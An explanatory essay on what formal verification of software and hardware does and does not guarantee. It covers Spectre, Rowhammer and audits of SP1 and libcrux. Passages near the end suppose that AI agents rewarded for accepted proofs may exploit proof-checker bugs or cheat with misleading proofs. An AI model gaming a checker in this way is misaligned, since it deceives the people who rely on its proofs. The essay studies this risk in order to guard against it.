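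Now that proofs take less work, what two people can do with a kernel or a processor has clearly changed. Combining proofs from different proof assistants is also easier. For example, an agent moved the whole xv6 project from Rocq to Lean with limited supervision. But agents can't verify a design they can't see, and people still have to agree on the definitions wherever two proofs meet. A chip maker could give agents its design and settle the definitions inside the company. Lee and Kang cite earlier work that checked processor designs against instruction sets, but much of it covered only runs of limited length or particular test programs.

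### Leaks through timing

Even a complete stack can leak a secret if its definitions do not mention time. Spectre, a class of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, uses the way fast processors predict what a program will do next. Suppose a kernel contains this code, and an attacker chooses `i`:

```
if (i < length)
    x = table[64 * data[i]]
```

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with small values of `i`, so the processor comes to predict that the test will succeed.
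2. The attacker supplies an `i` that is too large. Before the test is complete, the processor reads `data[i]`, which is now a secret byte from elsewhere in memory, and uses it to choose an entry of `table`.
3. The test fails, and the processor discards both results. However, the chosen entry stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recent data.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible entries. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

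The instruction set defines what the registers and memory contain after each instruction, and the processor restores these correctly after a wrong prediction. It therefore refines the instruction set, and every theorem about the program's results still holds. seL4's proof that programs cannot read one another's data explicitly excluded timing, so Spectre did not contradict it. Lee and Kang's processor also starts reading memory before it knows whether a prediction was right. Their theorem concerns the values that programs compute, so it would also hold for a processor with the Spectre leak.

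A proof can cover such leaks if the model includes the cache and the clock. Parfait's proofs do this, but only for small processors. A proof for a large processor would need a relational statement, like the one for the login check, that holds whatever the processor predicts.

### Memory faults and defective chips

Software proofs assume that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that this is often false. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly opening one row of cells can drain charge from the rows beside it. The researchers caused errors this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers used the effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a computer.

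If Alice has 100 pence and one particular bit of her balance flips, she has £10,486.76. The frame condition of `transfer` guarantees that no call changes anyone else's balance, and the proof is still valid. The balance changed because the memory did not behave as the model assumes.

Individual chips can also differ from their design. Manufacturers test every chip, but some faults appear only with certain data or after months of use. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported finding a few faulty cores in every several thousand machines. Facebook described a core that calculated the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156. Software that used the result as a file size treated non-empty files as empty.

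A proof can address both problems by assuming less about the hardware. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair any single wrong bit in a word, so a proof can assume that at most one bit per word goes wrong between repairs, instead of assuming that memory is perfect. A system can also run a calculation on three processors and take the majority result, and a proof can show that this result is right if at most one processor is faulty. Engineers still have to measure whether faults are that rare, and a determined attacker using Rowhammer may flip several bits in the same word.

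### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no amount of such work could prove a running program correct. His article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical object, from a program that makes a physical machine do something. People can prove theorems about an algorithm from definitions. A machine's behavior depends on physical causes such as electricity and heat, so people can learn about it only by observation, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

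Ten computer scientists called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous in a letter to the journal that had published it. Many of his critics replied that nobody in the field held the view he was attacking. A proof concerns a mathematical model of the machine, and engineers test separately whether the machine fits the model, just as they calculate the strength of a bridge and test the steel.

In the late 1980s Britain's Ministry of Defence promoted a processor called Viper as formally verified. Avra Cohn, who worked on its proofs at Cambridge, warned that they covered only some of the steps between the specification and the circuit, and that nobody can prove a physical device correct. A company that had bought rights to Viper later sued the ministry over its claims, but went out of business before the case came to court.

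Fetzer was right that a theorem cannot guarantee how a physical object behaves. The reply is still a good one, because it turns the remaining doubt into something people can test: they can test a model of an instruction set thoroughly once, then use it for every program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 tests for their model of the computer and found 35 differences when they compared the results with an emulator, a commercial RISC-V chip and a simulated processor. In one, the model carried out disk requests in the order the kernel sent them, while the emulator could reorder them. They changed the model and repaired the proof. Many of the other differences did not affect xv6.

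Such tests have the same limits as tests of software, and they can refute only what the model predicts. The official RISC-V definition doesn't specify how long a read from memory takes, so a processor with the Spectre leak would pass every test of whether it matches the definition. To find such a leak, someone first has to suspect that timing matters and add it to the model.

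## Judging a claim that software is verified

Suppose a company offers the bank a payment library that "has been formally verified". The bank can't redo the proofs, but many projects publish theirs, so it can examine the claim in six steps:

1. Find the exact theorem and read its conditions.
2. Find out which code the theorem covers, and which version.
3. List everything the proof uses without proving it.
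4. List the trusted computing base, such as the compiler and the proof checker.
5. Look for someone independent who has checked the proof and its statement.
6. Ask what people have tested outside the proof.

Much of this takes only a text search and patience. The cases below come from projects whose proofs outsiders have examined this way.

### The theorem behind the announcement

SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine from the company Succinct, runs a RISC-V program and produces a short cryptographic proof of the result, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1, covering 62 instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), written for the Ethereum Foundation, compares the announcement with the Lean files.

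SP1 records each instruction it executes as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. The theorem for the ADD instruction means that if a row satisfies the equations, is not padding and matches the machine's current state, then the next state is the one the official RISC-V definition requires.

This is narrower than "correctness". The theorem covers a single step, and joining the steps into a run of a whole program depends on parts of SP1 that have not been proved correct, according to the announcement. The theorem also shows only that SP1 accepts no wrong step, so a machine that rejected every step would satisfy it too.

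Some of the announced theorems were missing or faulty:

| Instructions | Announced | Proved | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory conditions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six had unfinished proofs, and one had no theorem |
| Total | 62 | 51 | |

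Four of the six unfinished proofs also had the wrong goal. They compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the definition for loading one byte, so finishing them would not have shown that the instructions were correct.

The same check is useful in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such claims, reports that for about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but it published the code next to the paper, and a hurried reader could conclude that the conjecture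 had been checked in Lean.

### Which code, and which version

Succinct produced the Lean files for SP1 by mechanically translating SP1's Rust code, but did not record which version it translated. Gunton recommends naming the exact versions of both the program and the RISC-V definition, and rerunning the translation and the proofs after every relevant change. Otherwise users can't tell whether a theorem applies to the release they are installing.

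If an AI system wrote the formal model by reading the code, the model may not describe that code at all. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude was asked to describe how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, implements the Raft protocol. Claude largely reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code. A reader should therefore ask how the formal model was connected to the program, and trust a mechanical translation or a proof of equivalence more than an AI system's reading of the code.

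### Axioms and hidden conditions

For an ordinary Lean proof, the command `#print axioms` lists at most three standard axioms, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the author left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example of what the list of axioms can expose. Lean's function for extracting part of a text had a bug. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. The security company combined the two results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean marked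 the proof as correct, but `#print axioms` showed that `native_decide` had added a fourth axiom, so the proof relies on the compiler.

The SP1 proofs declare four axioms of their own. Two of them state that certain RISC-V memory checks always succeed. This is true of SP1, but Lean ran out of steps when it tried to compute it. Another turns off an optional link to the host computer. The remaining one assumes that SP1's own memory protection is off. To see why this matters, let $r$ be 1 for a row that records a real instruction, let $t$ be 1 if SP1 looks that instruction up in the loaded program, and let $f$ be 1 if memory protection is on. Every row must satisfy

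$$(r - t)(f - 1) = 0$$

If $f = 0$, then $t = r$, so SP1 looks up every real instruction. If $f = 1$, the equation holds for any $t$, so it does not force SP1 to check that an instruction belongs to the program. The axiom sets $f = 0$, so the proofs do not cover SP1 with memory protection switched on, even though that sounds like the safer choice.

`#print axioms` does not list a theorem's own conditions, so a reader has to check those separately. The SP1 theorem for SLTI, an instruction that compares two numbers, was vacuous. A copying mistake had added a condition from a neighbouring theorem, so one number in the row had to be both 0 and 1. Alex Hicks found this by having an AI agent list every theorem with its conditions and judge each against the RISC-V definition. The agent also found the theorems with the wrong number of bytes. SLTI was easy to prove once someone removed the extra condition,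 so the instruction itself had been correct.

### Proofs that nobody ran

A published proof provides no assurance if the build never checks it. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance". Nine of the faults were in code without proofs, and four were in specifications or proofs.

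One faulty specification concerned ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on secret keys that Microsoft also verified. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to $d$ bits and later expands them again. To expand $y$, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the fraction:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

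The specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. Adding 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, is correct for the shrinking step, where 3,329 is the divisor. For $d = 1$ and $y = 0$, the specification gave 832 instead of 0.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so no valid proof could have shown that it met this specification. Anyone who tried to complete the proof would have discovered the mistake. It went unnoticed because, according to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the build settings made F*, the proof language, accept the relevant module without checking it.

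Another module contained a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. The build skipped slow-to-verify modules by default, and no script in the repository turned them on. The project's status page listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked it.

A reader can look for this kind of problem without understanding the cryptography. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises Kobeissi's audit in four steps: find the code and modules that the build excludes from checking, compare the specification with the published standard, confirm that the solver receives the proof obligations, and compare the results with the project's public claims. In F*, searching for `admit` and `lax` is a good start.

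Cryspen's co-founder replied on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), writing that recent bugs had been in unverified parts and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software, where Kobeissi works, answered the same day with the two faults above and a third, a missing step in the specification of encryption. Symbolic Software's answer shows that some of the code was not verified, but not that verified code gave wrong results, because the Rust code was right in all three cases. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before it enters the library, which can't have been true of modules that the build accepted unchecked.

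Symbolic Software sells security audits and Cryspen sells verified software, so both have a commercial interest in the argument. The criticism cites files and line numbers that anyone can check, so the motive matters less. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries. It also runs the proofs on every change and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has proved for which processors.

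### Faults around lean-zip

The trusted computing base of a proof depends on how people use the result. The Lean program lean-zip depends on Lean's runtime, but SP1's Lean files do not, because nobody runs them in production.

In April 2026 kirancodes tested this boundary. He removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that Claude would not see that the code had proofs and give up early, then asked it to find bugs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code, and the two bugs already mentioned were in code the proofs did not cover.

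One was in the runtime. To store $n$ bytes, Lean reserved $24 + n$ bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated this sum in 64 bits. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can state that its contents take up $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, and then

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23$$

which wraps round to 23. Lean would reserve 23 bytes and then read far more into them. Every version of Lean had this bug. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) lists the repair, after which Lean reports that it is out of memory.

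The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make it request several exabytes of memory and crash. This part had no theorems, so anyone who had checked which files the proofs covered would have known to test it. The runtime bug was harder to foresee, because listing the runtime as trusted does not reveal what is wrong with it.

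### When the proof checker is wrong

Proof checkers are programs too, and a bug in one may let it accept a proof of a false statement, such as 2 = 5. Earlier in 2026, Stérin used an AI model to search for such proofs and found several that Rocq accepted, but none that Lean's official checker accepted. This is a practical concern because Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries are in Rocq.

Such a bug does not mean that existing proofs are wrong. Most known ones need a carefully built input that nobody would write while honestly trying to prove something. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, from a possibly malicious one. An AI agent that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof does not fit neatly into either category, because it may exploit a bug without anyone having intended it to.

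Lean's clean record ended in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's official checker had failed to examine certain unused parts of a type definition, and the "disproof" contained an invalid expression there (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) listed fixes for three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by OpenAI's internal models.

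Independent checkers help because a false proof has to get past all of them. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one in a thousand of the false proofs it receives. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only one in a million:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Real checkers are less independent than this. One called lean4lean is derived from the official checker and had the same bug. Another, nanoda, is a separate program in Rust, but a week-old version also accepted the Collatz "disproof" because the same invalid expression triggered an unrelated bug. The up-to-date version rejected it. Multiplying probabilities makes sense for accidental errors, but an adversary can look for one input that every checker wrongly accepts.

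Lean has since made such inputs harder to find. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four more checkers, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, so it also has a Rust version, with a proof that this version follows the same algorithm. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

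Proof checkers cannot detect that a formal statement means something other than its readers think, however many checkers are used. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean statement required the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so $6 - 20$ is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. All six checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested, the two primes added up to the target only when it was 6.

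The same mistake could make a specification of `transfer` wrong. If Alice has 20 pence and pays Bob 30, natural-number subtraction leaves her with 0 while Bob gains 30, so the bank has created 10 pence. A precondition that Alice has enough money prevents this, but someone has to remember to include it.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, from September 2026, describes a bet on how long such a trick could fool experts. Two specialists, Max and Thomas, staked $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of an important result would survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Max expects it to, because training that rewards success tends to produce models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts would catch them in time, because Lean lets people inspect a proof in many ways and a trick is unlikely to look normal in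 all of them. He admits his analysis barely covers misleading statements. Karazoupis's example suggests that those deserve at least as much attention as bugs in the checkers.

### What the tests found

Gunton's audit of SP1 began with the official RISC-V test suite. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests for the relevant instructions. One failed test covered an instruction that SP1 had never implemented. The other covered the jump instruction JALR, which must clear the last bit of the address it calculates.

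SP1 did not clear the lowest bit of the jump address. If the register contains 2,001 and the offset is 4, the sum is 2,005 and the program should jump to 2,004. SP1 kept 2,005 and crashed because that is not a multiple of 4. The theorem for JALR, the jump instruction, assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it was true but did not apply to this input. Compilers almost never produce such a jump, but an attacker might use one to stop the machine. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

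Tests check only the code that runs on the machines used for testing. The most damaging fault in libcrux was in code that substituted for a special processor instruction. The substitute handled byte order wrongly on some machines, which caused decryption failures in Signal. Bhargavan, who had written it, explained that the newer ARM machines used for testing never ran it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the tests covered the processors and settings the buyer uses.

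### The dispute over the word "verified"

Keles wants people to name the properties they proved instead of saying "formally verified software". He argues that the phrase used to be safe enough because a proof took so much work that no researcher would spend years and risk their reputation on a trivial property. Other specialists also reviewed the results and built on them. None of this applies when an agent can produce a proof overnight.

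Tolmach and Klaus agree that when proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model. They cite an agent that wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original.

Bhargavan argues in defence that a proof with a clear boundary removes whole classes of error and helps reviewers see where to look for the rest. The evidence comes from HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified source, and about 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, or 1.3 per cent of the total. Over nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan reports that large verified components stayed free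 of bugs throughout.

This defence is a strong argument for proofs but a weaker one for the label "verified". As Symbolic Software (2026) points out, people whose messages failed to decrypt did not care which side of the boundary the bug was on. The defence also works only if the stated boundary is accurate. The libcrux status page would have led reviewers to skip modules that F* had never checked, which is worse than having no status page.

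Keles's proposal costs little and would have prevented much of the trouble in these cases. For `transfer`, the bank could ask its supplier for a statement like this:

> Verus proved that `transfer` in release 2.4 moves exactly the requested amount between two different accounts and changes no other balance. The proof assumes that the paying account holds enough money, that calls never overlap and that the power stays on. It relies on Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler and the processor. The code that contacts other banks has tests but no proof.

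This statement is longer than "formally verified", but a bank that handles thousands of payments at once would see immediately that the proof does not cover how it plans to use the function.
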